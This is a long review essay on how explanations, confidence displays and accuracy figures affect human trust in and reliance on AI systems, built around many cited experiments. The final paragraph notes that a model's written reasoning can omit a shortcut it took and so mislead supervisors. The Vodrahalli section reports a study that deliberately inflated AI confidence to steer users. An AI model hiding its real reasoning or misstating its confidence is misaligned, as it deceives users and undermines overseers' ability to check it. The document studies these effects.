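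Whatever type of explanation a system gives, the user still has to process it into a mental model. Alarcon and Capiola use separate terms for the system's output (explainability), the user's processing of it (interpretability) and the resulting model (understanding). The distinction is useful because a system can do well on one and badly on the next. Computer scientists often use "interpretable" for a model simple enough to follow, and Alarcon and Capiola sometimes do too. According to Alarcon and Capiola, novices in a well-known series of experiments on forecasting students' grades had to make sense of regression weights. The weights explained the forecast completely, but the novices may not have understood them.

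People can also confidently misinterpret an explanation. Alarcon and Capiola cite a 2024 study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which novices trusted numerical output simply because it was numerical. Alarcon and Capiola's own illustration, the LIME picture of an aeroplane, can also be misread. It has green and red patches, and the caption describes the red ones as negative information, while the text describes them as the five least relevant parts of the image. A reader could therefore conclude either that the red patches count against the label "civilian aeroplane" or that they hardly matter.

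People may also understand a system only partially. Alarcon and Capiola describe a study by Julien Colin and colleagues in which maps of what a model attended to helped people understand its biases but not the cases in which it failed. To decide when to rely on the model, people most need to know about its failures.

### Does transparency belong to the system or the user?

Chen and colleagues define transparency as an interface's capacity to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Alarcon and Capiola credit Lyons with the idea that transparency concerns the user's ability to detect how a system operates. They themselves describe it as a process that runs from the machine's output to the user's understanding, and note that a system can be transparent to one person but opaque to another who lacks the relevant knowledge.

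An experiment from 2025 shows why we need separate terms for what a system discloses and how transparent it seems. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people check a model that classified animals as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, participants saw 15 pictures together for 18 seconds. They lost 25 cents from a $5 bonus for each wrong classification that remained. The model got five pictures wrong in every round and marked each of them with a yellow border, which meant low confidence. Half of the participants saw errors only on cats and dogs, while the other half saw errors only on other small mammals, such as squirrels, which all participants knew the model could not classify.

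Both groups had the same kind of display and the same introduction to the model, but the people who saw it fail on squirrels rated its process as clearer than the other group did (3.18 against 2.85 out of 5). The ratings came from a questionnaire that covered, among other things, whether the model's decision-making was transparent. Participants' written answers suggest that the ratings differed because a squirrel among cats and dogs was an obvious reason for an error, whereas people who saw a mislabelled cat had to guess whether the lighting, the angle or the breed was the cause.

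The difference is modest (0.37 standard deviations, p = 0.039), and only this one of the four questionnaire measures differed between the groups. A strict correction for four comparisons would require p below 0.0125, so the difference could be chance. Even if it is real, the feeling of transparency didn't help people correct more errors. The squirrel group corrected 4.25 of the five errors per round and the other group 4.57, although the squirrel group was about half a second faster. Harris and colleagues suggest that the squirrel group may have become complacent, but they allow that such a small gap in performance could be spurious.

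A user's perception that a system is transparent can therefore be mistaken. Ehsan's novices would have rated their numbers as highly transparent.

### When each kind matters

Alarcon and Capiola predict that the three kinds of information matter at different times. Purpose should matter most at the start, when users haven't yet seen what the system can do. Performance should matter throughout, at least after the first interaction, since hardly anyone would use a machine without some feedback on how well it worked. Process should matter mainly after an error or an unexpected result, because that is when people want to know what went wrong.

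The part about performance is the easiest to believe, but the part about purpose conflicts with some of the older research. Lee and See describe how operators in Zuboff's study came to trust new technology first through trial and error, then by understanding how it worked, and last through faith, which Lee and See count as a form of purpose. But Muir and Moray found that faith came early. Some of this disagreement may arise because "purpose" can mean both what a program is for and the user's confidence that it will serve them well in situations they haven't seen. A user can learn what a program is for before switching it on, but might need months to develop that confidence.

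Alarcon and Capiola cite two experiments by Harris's group for the claim about process, one from 2024 and the 2025 experiment with the squirrels, but neither really tests it. In the 2025 experiment, everyone saw 25 errors and rated the model once, at the end, so their ratings can't be compared with those of people who saw no errors or with ratings made before the first error. The experiment shows at most that the type of error affects how well people think they understand the process.

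The 2024 experiment used similar pictures with only 23 people, who each worked with four models. The models classified either 14 or 10 of the 15 pictures correctly and marked either one or five as low-confidence. People did worst with the model that classified 10 correctly and marked only one as low-confidence. The markings made little difference with the more accurate models. This fits the idea that users need more information once a system starts to fail. But a confidence marking is information about performance, and the experiment didn't measure people's interest in process or their perception of it.

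A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. An experimenter could add a button that reveals how the model works, vary the round in which the first error appears, and count how often people press the button before and after that error. Alarcon and Capiola also cite history as evidence, saying that governments and companies took little interest in how neural networks worked until the networks began to make mistakes in risky settings. That may well be true, but institutions might behave this way even if individual users didn't.

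### What happens when a system discloses more

The SAT model has led to some of the more careful experiments on disclosure. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a group of unmanned vehicles with an agent that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so an operator who always followed its advice would have been wrong on 9 of the 24.

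Operators performed better as transparency increased. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable, without a heavier workload or slower responses. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which workload and response time increased as performance improved.

Trust increased even though the agent was equally reliable at every level. Chen and colleagues had warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency, because disclosure ought to lower trust in an unreliable agent. The operators may have trusted the agent too little at first, or the fuller display may have made it look more competent. The improvement in performance makes the first explanation more plausible, but we can't determine from average trust which is correct.

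Tatasciore et al. (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had people choose the best unmanned vehicle for a task, with advice from an automated system. When the system was more transparent, people used its advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Information about the system's confidence had no net effect. People relied on the advice less when confidence was low, but they rejected good advice as well as bad.

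The results for showing uncertainty, which is part of level 3, are mixed. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding it to a display did not raise trust further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another interface for unmanned vehicles, showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, but operators performed better. A designer who relied on users' ratings might therefore have removed information that helped them.

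Performance information can also do harm. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment in which people looked for cancer with help from AI. Those told about the AI's accuracy did worse, and the researchers blamed over-reliance. This isn't so surprising if the information was an overall figure, like the photograph program's 84%.

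Reviews that pool many experiments suggest that explanations play a limited role in trust. A 2025 meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Alarcon and Capiola call the correlation modest and add that performance was more robustly related to trust. A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better. Good explanations should raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. If explanations raised trust regardless of a system's quality, they would promote systems without helping people judge them.

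A more informative question is whether explanations help people make better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. People given an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people who worked unaided (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the answer alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

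Haag also compared three types of explanation: those that show which inputs mattered, those that show what change would have altered the answer, and those that give similar examples. The type made no significant difference. But all three mainly disclose process, or why the model gave its answer, so disclosing purpose or performance instead could still have a different effect. The drone experiments can't settle this either, because they changed several kinds of information at once.

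### When an explanation should lower trust

In the best-known example of an explanation that rightly lowers trust, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learnt to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. The researchers showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. They then used LIME to highlight the parts of the pictures responsible for the answers. After seeing that these parts were snow, only 3 students trusted the classifier.

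The classifier's score of eight out of ten accurately recorded its performance on those pictures. The process information showed that this accuracy would not last and that the classifier would fail on huskies in snow and wolves on grass. A student could therefore predict its errors rather than just think less of it. Someone whose pictures always show wolves in snow and never show huskies in snow might reasonably go on using it.

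Ordinary evaluators react to such faults too. *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* describes three experiments in which people assessed programs that classify text. Patterns of error in the explanations made people less willing to recommend a system and less likely to choose the more accurate one. Whether that was wise depends on whether the pattern, like the snow, revealed a fault that didn't show in the accuracy figure.

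Process information can also make people rely on a system less than they should. MIT Sloan describes research on employees who allocated stock with the help of an algorithm they could interpret. They made up stories about how its inputs led to its recommendations, and because they believed they understood it, they often overruled it. When this algorithm and an uninterpretable one performed about equally well, overruling it led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

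## Perceptibility: whether the user notices and takes in what is shown

An accurate warning doesn't help a user who never takes it in. Suppose the photograph program shows a confidence score for each label. A busy user may never look at the score, and another may look but not know what "log-odds 0.4" means. A third may understand the score but lose track of it while also thinking about the image, the label, the type of camera and a countdown clock. All three could accept the same wrong label, but a designer might need to move the score to help the first user, present it differently for the second, and take something else off the screen for the third.

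### Where people look

In the early 2000s, Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a formula to predict where pilots look in a cockpit. Its name, SEEV, comes from its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. For any area of a display, the formula is:

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

- S is salience, or how strongly the area stands out through colour, brightness or movement.
- EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to the area from wherever the person is already looking.
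- EX is expectancy, or how often the person expects to find something new there.
- V is value, or how much the information matters to the task.

The lowercase letters are weights. P(A) stands for the probability of attending to the area, but in practice it is a score for comparing areas. Some versions multiply expectancy by value, so that an area's importance adds nothing to its score if nothing there ever changes.

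The table applies the formula to the photograph program, using invented ratings from 0 to 3 and setting every weight to 1. Expectancy is low for the confidence displays because confidence is high on most photographs.

| Area of the screen | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Label under the photograph | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
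| Confidence graph at the top of the screen | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same graph beside the photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Coloured border around the photograph | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the screen has the photograph, the label and one confidence display, and the user divides attention in proportion to the scores. The graph at the top gets 1/16 of the user's attention, or 6%. Moving it beside the photograph raises this to 4/19, or 21%, and replacing it with a coloured border raises it to 6/21, or 29%. If the border were green on every photograph, its expectancy and value would fall to zero, but it would still waste 3/18 of the user's attention, or 17%, because it stands out.

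The SEEV formula suits experienced pilots better than newcomers, because experienced pilots already know which instruments matter. A newcomer has to look at a confidence display for a while to learn whether it is worth looking at. SEEV also predicts only where attention goes, but people can notice a coloured border in their peripheral vision, or look straight at a number without taking it in.

### A graph that went unused

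Alarcon and Capiola use several experiments to argue that the placement of information affects whether people use it. In one, by Ling, Zhang and Du (2024), a graph of an AI's confidence appeared at the top of the screen, some distance from the target that participants were examining. The confidence information was unimportant to their decisions, and eye tracking indicated that they didn't use it. In experiments by Alarcon's group and Harris's group, also from 2024, the confidence display was conspicuous and close to the image, and participants used it.

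In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues analysed written comments from the Alarcon group's experiment. In each of ten rounds, 130 people had 15 seconds to check a model's labels on 15 pictures of cats and dogs, about three of which were mislabelled. As in the squirrel experiment, a yellow border meant low confidence, here below 80%, and the other pictures had green borders. Participants lost 25 cents of a $10 bonus for each picture still mislabelled at the end of a round. Some worked with a calibrated model, whose confidence roughly tracked its accuracy, and the others with an uncalibrated model that was highly confident even when wrong.

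A trustworthy border is very useful when users have only one second per picture. If yellow marked exactly the three errors, a user who looked only at those pictures would have five seconds for each. People with the calibrated model performed better, and one reported that "the green was correct approximately 95% of the time". Another was losing the bonus until they concentrated on the yellow borders. Comments about colour or confidence were also more common with the calibrated model. The paper reports 176% more, though its cutoffs suggest that the correct figure is 1.76 times as many. This comparison is rough, because Meyers and colleagues used a 30% cutoff instead of a statistical test, and one person's answers could count several times.

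The borders were in the same place for both groups, so placement can't explain why one group used them more. More likely, the calibrated model's borders were worth using. One participant ignored the colours because they had enough time to check every picture, and said they would probably have used the colours if more labels had been wrong. This was not a failure of perceptibility, because the participant had noticed the display and decided they didn't need it.

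The contrast with Ling's experiment is therefore less clear than it looks. Ling's display was a graph, which takes longer to read than a two-colour border, and Alarcon and Capiola suggest that it went unused because it was far away and hard to process. Ling's experiment also examined explanations, which may have drawn attention away from the graph. The Alarcon group compared informative borders with uninformative ones, and the Harris group varied the model's accuracy and confidence. Neither comparison shows whether moving the borders would have changed the results.

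An experimenter could test whether the graph was too far from the images or too hard to read by comparing four displays: a graph or a set of coloured squares, each placed either beside the images or at the top of the screen. If distance was the problem, both the graph and the squares should work poorly at the top. If the graph was hard to read, it should work poorly in both places.

Such a test would need eye tracking, because a display can affect people without changing their overall results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, confidence information had no net effect, but people took longer to decide and reported a higher workload when confidence was low, so they had clearly noticed it. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used eye movements in a monitoring task to estimate how far people relied on an AI's messages, because results alone may not show whether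 people had properly checked the messages.

The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three papers that examined how a system communicates its certainty. One compared phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" with "The answer is…", and another used numerical scores.

### Reading the display

A two-colour border is quick to read because it leaves out most of the information. Confidence of 79% and confidence of 20% both appear as yellow, though they call for different responses. The user of the photograph program is right 75% of the time when working alone, so the best cutoff is 75%. With a cutoff of 80%, a user who rejects every yellow label will reject some that are 75 to 80% likely to be right, and do slightly worse on those than by accepting them. The Alarcon group chose 80% as a conservative figure based on earlier research into when people rely on automation,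 but a designer who knew how accurate the users were could choose a better one.

About one man in twelve also has some difficulty telling red from green, and may confuse yellow with green as well, but participants in that experiment had to confirm that they weren't colour-blind. Adding a word or a symbol would help colour-blind users without much inconvenience to anyone else.

The same output can be easier to read in one format than in another. LIME, for example, can show the important patches of an image alone on a black background or highlight them with a translucent overlay on the full image. Alarcon and Capiola point out that the context is unclear when the patches appear alone. A user who sees a green fragment on black has to work out whether it was part of a wing or a hill, but can see this at once with the overlay.

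### Too much information

Users can fail to take in even a legible display if they have too much else to think about, because each new item may displace another from working memory. Alarcon and Capiola, citing Wickens and Carswell, distinguish between signals that repeat one message and signals that carry different messages. A yellow border and the word "unsure" both indicate uncertainty, so a user who misses one may notice the other. If the display shows a border, a heat map and a note about the camera, the user has to combine different messages, which may conflict.

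*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports the best-known experiments on the drawbacks of showing users more. In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features, such as floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each feature, while for others the model was a black box. The models were functionally identical, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they saw.

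People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. And when the model made a large error on an unusual apartment, they were less able to notice and correct it than people who couldn't see the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the reason. In a later experiment, they drew participants' attention to what was odd about the apartment, and the disadvantage disappeared.

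That last result suggests that the weights overloaded people by drawing their attention away from the apartment itself, where the clue was. If their working memory had simply been full, an extra message should have made things worse.

In these experiments, seeing the model's weights made no general difference to how closely people followed it. The harm appeared when the model made a large mistake, which is when an operator's judgement matters most. Alarcon and Capiola therefore overstate the result when they cite the experiments as evidence that people agree more with a model that explains itself, whether or not it is right.

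They also describe a 2019 study by Mackay and colleagues of the feedback that self-driving vehicles give their occupants. Too much information led to over-trust and worse performance on a visual search task. Overload easily explains the worse performance, but not the over-trust. People may have taken a busy display as a sign of a capable vehicle, or they may have been too occupied to check on it, as Alarcon and Capiola say can happen under a heavy workload. These explanations call for different remedies, because a simpler display would give people time to check but might also look less impressive.

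Alarcon and Capiola report that Ngo (2025) found a curved relationship between transparency and performance, in which too much transparency made performance worse. A peak in performance is plausible, but its position must depend on the task, the user and what the designer adds. The operators in the drone experiment by Mercado and colleagues did best with the fullest display, so they seem not to have reached a peak. Designers also can't find the peak by counting items on a screen, because one irrelevant chart may harm performance more than several useful words.

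### The effort of reading an explanation

People also skip information that they could have understood, because reading it takes mental effort, whereas effort in SEEV is the work of moving the eyes or head. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the mental effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and tested this in five studies with 731 participants. Participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

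The photograph program shows why skipping explanations can be sensible. Suppose each wrong label costs the user 25 cents, and an explanation reveals whether blur has affected the program. On a blurred image, the user can then rely on their own judgment, which is 75% accurate, instead of the program's, which is 60% accurate. This saves an average of 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 cents. On a clear image, the explanation changes nothing. Since one image in five is blurred, reading every explanation saves an average of 0.75 cents per image. If the user values their time at a cent per second, an explanation that takes two seconds to read costs 2 cents, so it isn't worth opening every time.

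If blurred images had a yellow border, the user could read explanations only where they were worth 3.75 cents, which would justify spending two seconds on each. (A border that marked blurred images perfectly would make the explanation unnecessary, but real warnings are less exact.) This may be the best argument for showing a brief signal first and leaving the details for people who want them.

The balance differs between people. Cau and Spano (2025) found that people with a low "need for cognition", meaning they get less enjoyment from hard thinking, relied on a model more appropriately when they had local explanations, which deal with a single prediction instead of the whole model. This fits the idea that users weigh the effort involved, because a local explanation leaves them less to work out.

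### Vivid cues

Making a cue vivid helps people notice it, but can also lead them to give it more weight. In a 2001 experiment by Michelle Yeh and Wickens, people searched for targets in simulated terrain while an automated cue indicated where a target might be. When the imagery was more realistic, people trusted the cue more and followed it more often, even though realistic imagery is not evidence that a cue is accurate.

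Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) used the same tendency to help people combine readings from several parts of a display, some of which were more reliable than others. When brightness indicated reliability, people gave more weight to the reliable readings. Brightening the wrong readings would presumably make people's judgements worse, so a designer who makes a warning more prominent needs to know how often it is right.

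Fluent text may have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, people identified dog breeds with help from an AI. They saw a heat map of what the AI had used, either alone or with a written explanation by GPT-4o. With the text, people were more confident and more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but no more accurate overall. The text added reasons as well as vividness, so its content may have persuaded some people. Comparing long and short versions of the same reasons would show how much of the effect came from the writing.

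## Veridicality: whether what is shown is true of the system

A display that users notice and understand can still mislead them. The photograph program might show 95% confidence in labels that are right only 60% of the time. It might highlight an animal's ears as the reason for a label that was based on the snow in the background. That explanation would not be faithful, meaning that it would not report what produced the output. Or the program might come with an accuracy figure that is correct for the developers' test photographs but not for the user's own.

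Developers need different checks for these faults. They can compare stated confidence with results, but to test an explanation they have to change the program's input and see what it does. They may never see a user's photographs, so they may not be able to check whether an accuracy figure applies to them.

### Measuring calibration

Computer scientists often measure how well stated confidence matches accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a program's outputs into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of outputs that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

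ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, N is the total number, and confₘ and accₘ are the bin's average confidence and accuracy.

Suppose the photograph program shows 85% confidence on every clear photograph and 80% on every blurred one. For 100 photographs and bins five points wide, the calculation is:

| Bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
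|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–84% (blurred) | 20 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| 85–89% (clear) | 80 | 85% | 90% | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.08, so the stated confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. The figures are the same as the user's expectations in the earlier example of poor resolution, so the average confidence again matches the program's accuracy of 84%, and the error can't be seen from the average.

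The result depends on the bins. If they were ten points wide, all 100 photographs would fall into the same one and the ECE would be zero. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, acknowledge that the measure can underestimate the true error. A low ECE does not make a display useful. A program that showed 84% on every photograph would be perfectly calibrated, but the user couldn't tell which labels to reject.

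### Overconfident and underconfident advice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how an AI's miscalibrated confidence affects its users. They asked 126 people to identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI's average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the rest, but it was right on 70% of the photographs for everyone. People working alone were right on about 65%. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

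Most people didn't notice the miscalibration. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified it correctly, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. The groups reported similar trust, but people followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice more often and rejected more of the underconfident AI's correct advice. Advice from the calibrated AI improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

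In Li and colleagues' experiment, "calibrated" means only that the average confidence matched the average accuracy, so the display in the table above would also have counted as calibrated. The experiment therefore shows the effect of raising or lowering confidence in general, not of making it accurate for each photograph.

In a second experiment, another 126 people were told before ten practice photographs whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and during practice they learnt which answers were correct. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault, but their decisions were hardly better than in the first experiment. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and their gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not reliably different from the earlier 7.2. With the underconfident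 AI, the gain was 7.0 points, compared with 6.5 earlier. Disclosure also lowered people's trust in the AI's predictions, although these were as accurate as before.

The wording of the notices may partly explain this. The notice about the overconfident AI used the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone 65% confident in their own answer would reject advice shown at 80% if they subtracted 20 points, leaving 60%, but accept it if they subtracted the correct 10, leaving 70%. The wording can't explain the result for the underconfident AI, though, because that notice also exaggerated the gap, which should have made people accept more advice. Li and colleagues suggest that people judged the AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill. Whatever the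 cause, showing users a corrected figure would probably help them more than telling them the displayed one is wrong.

### When exaggeration helps

False confidence can also improve decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or how much someone earned. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants and was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. People changed their response only about half the time.

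Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would react to advice and the other how far their answer would move. They then searched for the change in the advice's stated confidence that would lead the simulated people to the best final answers. The best change kept each recommended answer the same but made it look more certain. In a new experiment, Americans who saw the exaggerated advice did better on nearly all the tasks than those who saw the original. Among British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

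In a simplified example, a user is right on 75% of certain photographs and knows it, but accepts the program's label only if its displayed confidence is more than 10 points above their own. The program is right on 80% of these photographs and displays 80% confidence, so the user rejects its labels and stays at 75%. If it displayed 86%, the user would accept the labels and be right on 80%, because the false figure would make up for their reluctance to take good advice.

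The method therefore works only if the advice is better than the user's own judgement and the user gives it too little weight. In these experiments the advice was right on 78 to 90% of questions, while people alone were right on 64 to 73%. The benefit was largest for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. A user who accepted advice too readily would instead need a program that understated its confidence.

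This probably explains why exaggeration helped with city photographs in one study and hurt in the other. Li's AI was only about 5 points better than its users, while the advice in the Vodrahalli study was about 17 points better on cities. Li's participants with the calibrated AI also seem to have used it selectively. If they started near the average of 65%, they finished at about 77%, better than either they or the AI could do alone. Exaggerated confidence would have made them less selective.

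So good reliance does not always require true information, and Alarcon and Capiola's condition can't be a universal rule. But a user who discovered the exaggeration might well start to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test this, since they gave no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt over time. They acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

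### Faithful and random explanations

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied whether explanations were faithful. They built three programs to detect offensive tweets. The first was right 97% of the time and the second 76%. The third was right only 3% of the time because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Each program either highlighted the four words that most influenced its answer, highlighted four words at random, or gave no explanation.

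To check fidelity, the researchers deleted everything except the highlighted words and ran the program again. The program gave its original answer at least 97% of the time with the influential words, and 72 to 77% of the time with the random words. Half of the tweets were offensive, so guessing would score about 50%. The test shows that the influential words were enough to produce the answer, but not that the program ignored the other words.

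Participants classified 15 tweets alone and then classified the same tweets with one of the programs. The researchers analysed 286 people's responses, including these average ratings of trust:

| Program's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Random highlighting reduced trust in the middling program, while faithful highlighting did not raise trust in any program. People rated the best program equally whether its highlighting was faithful or random.

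Their behaviour was less reassuring. When the best program made a mistake, 36% of people who saw the influential words gave up a correct answer for its wrong one, compared with 17% of those who saw random words and 6% of those who saw no explanation. These figures are uncertain because each group had only about 32 people, and each person had about one chance to make this error. If the effect is real, a plausible reason is that an insult looks like good grounds for calling a tweet offensive, even when one friend is teasing another. A faithful explanation shows what a program relied on, but the user still has to judge whether that was a good reason.

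The worst program was as informative as the best one, because anyone who reversed all of its answers would have been right 97% of the time. Yet participants rated it much less predictable than the best program, at about 2 compared with 3. They seem to have confused being wrong with being unpredictable, and so missed a simple mental model that would have made the program very useful.

### Explanations without content

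Some explanations are neither true nor false because they contain almost no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% agreed when the only reason given was "because I have to make copies". For larger favours, a real reason worked better than an empty one.

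In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a diet app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the app was.

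On most questions about trust, the median answer was 4 out of 5 with either kind of explanation and 3 with none. The app recommended a salad for lunch, which four out of ten people chose in each group given explanations and nobody chose in the group without them. With groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and Eiband and colleagues sensibly describe their results without running statistical tests.

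The empty explanations had some content. The one for lunch promised the best result if the user followed the recommendation, and all four people in that group who chose the salad wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise rather than to the presence of a reason. The detailed explanations were also fictional, because the app had no algorithm behind it, so the experiment compared explanations with more and less content rather than true and false ones.

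Other studies found that poor explanations made people more sceptical. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people judge, with an AI's help, whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans.

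These results are consistent with each other if users check an explanation against what they already know, since they can't check it against the program's workings. An explanation that picks out random words in a tweet looks wrong to anyone who can read the tweet. Most people have opinions about songs, and Spillner's participants tended to follow their own intuition. But a user who can't work out the nutritional value of a lunch has little basis for disagreeing with a diet app. An unfaithful explanation is therefore most likely to be believed where users know least, which is also where they most need help. Nourani's result also suggests the opposite danger, that people will distrust an accurate program because it works in an unfamiliar way.

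### True figures that don't apply

Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. The photograph program's 84% comes from a set in which a fifth of the photographs are blurred. If b is the share of blurred photographs in a user's collection, the program's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.3b. For someone who photographs children indoors and blurs half the pictures, accuracy is 75%, no better than that person could do alone. If more than half are blurred, accepting every label is worse than ignoring the program.

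A designer can make the 84% more precise by adding "on test photographs, 20% of them blurred". This removes any doubt that the figure is true, but the user still has to compare the test set with their own photographs.

Experience can correct the impression left by a published accuracy figure if users can see how well the program performs. Users who never learn the right answers can rely only on the figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they observed. Both affected trust, measured by questionnaire and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's.

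### What readers infer from a language model

A language model calculates probabilities as it writes, and researchers can use them to estimate its confidence in an answer. Users normally see only the text and have to guess how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues studied this with 301 people and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

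The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models' own confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only about 0.6. These people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their ECE was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

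Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people treated length as a sign of quality. Training may encourage long, assured answers, because developers often adjust models towards answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer detail.

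The wording of an answer strongly affected people's confidence in it. They were least confident when it began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In these, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a reanalysis of existing responses, it shows what matched wording could achieve but not how a model that always used it would perform.

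Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but could not come up with better ones. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the size of the overconfidence may be different with current systems. The length effect may last longer because it comes from the readers.

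### Written reasoning and reports

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, even though it looks to a user or supervisor like the most direct process information available. If a model takes a shortcut and leaves it out of the reasoning, the text can mislead the reader even when everything in it is true.

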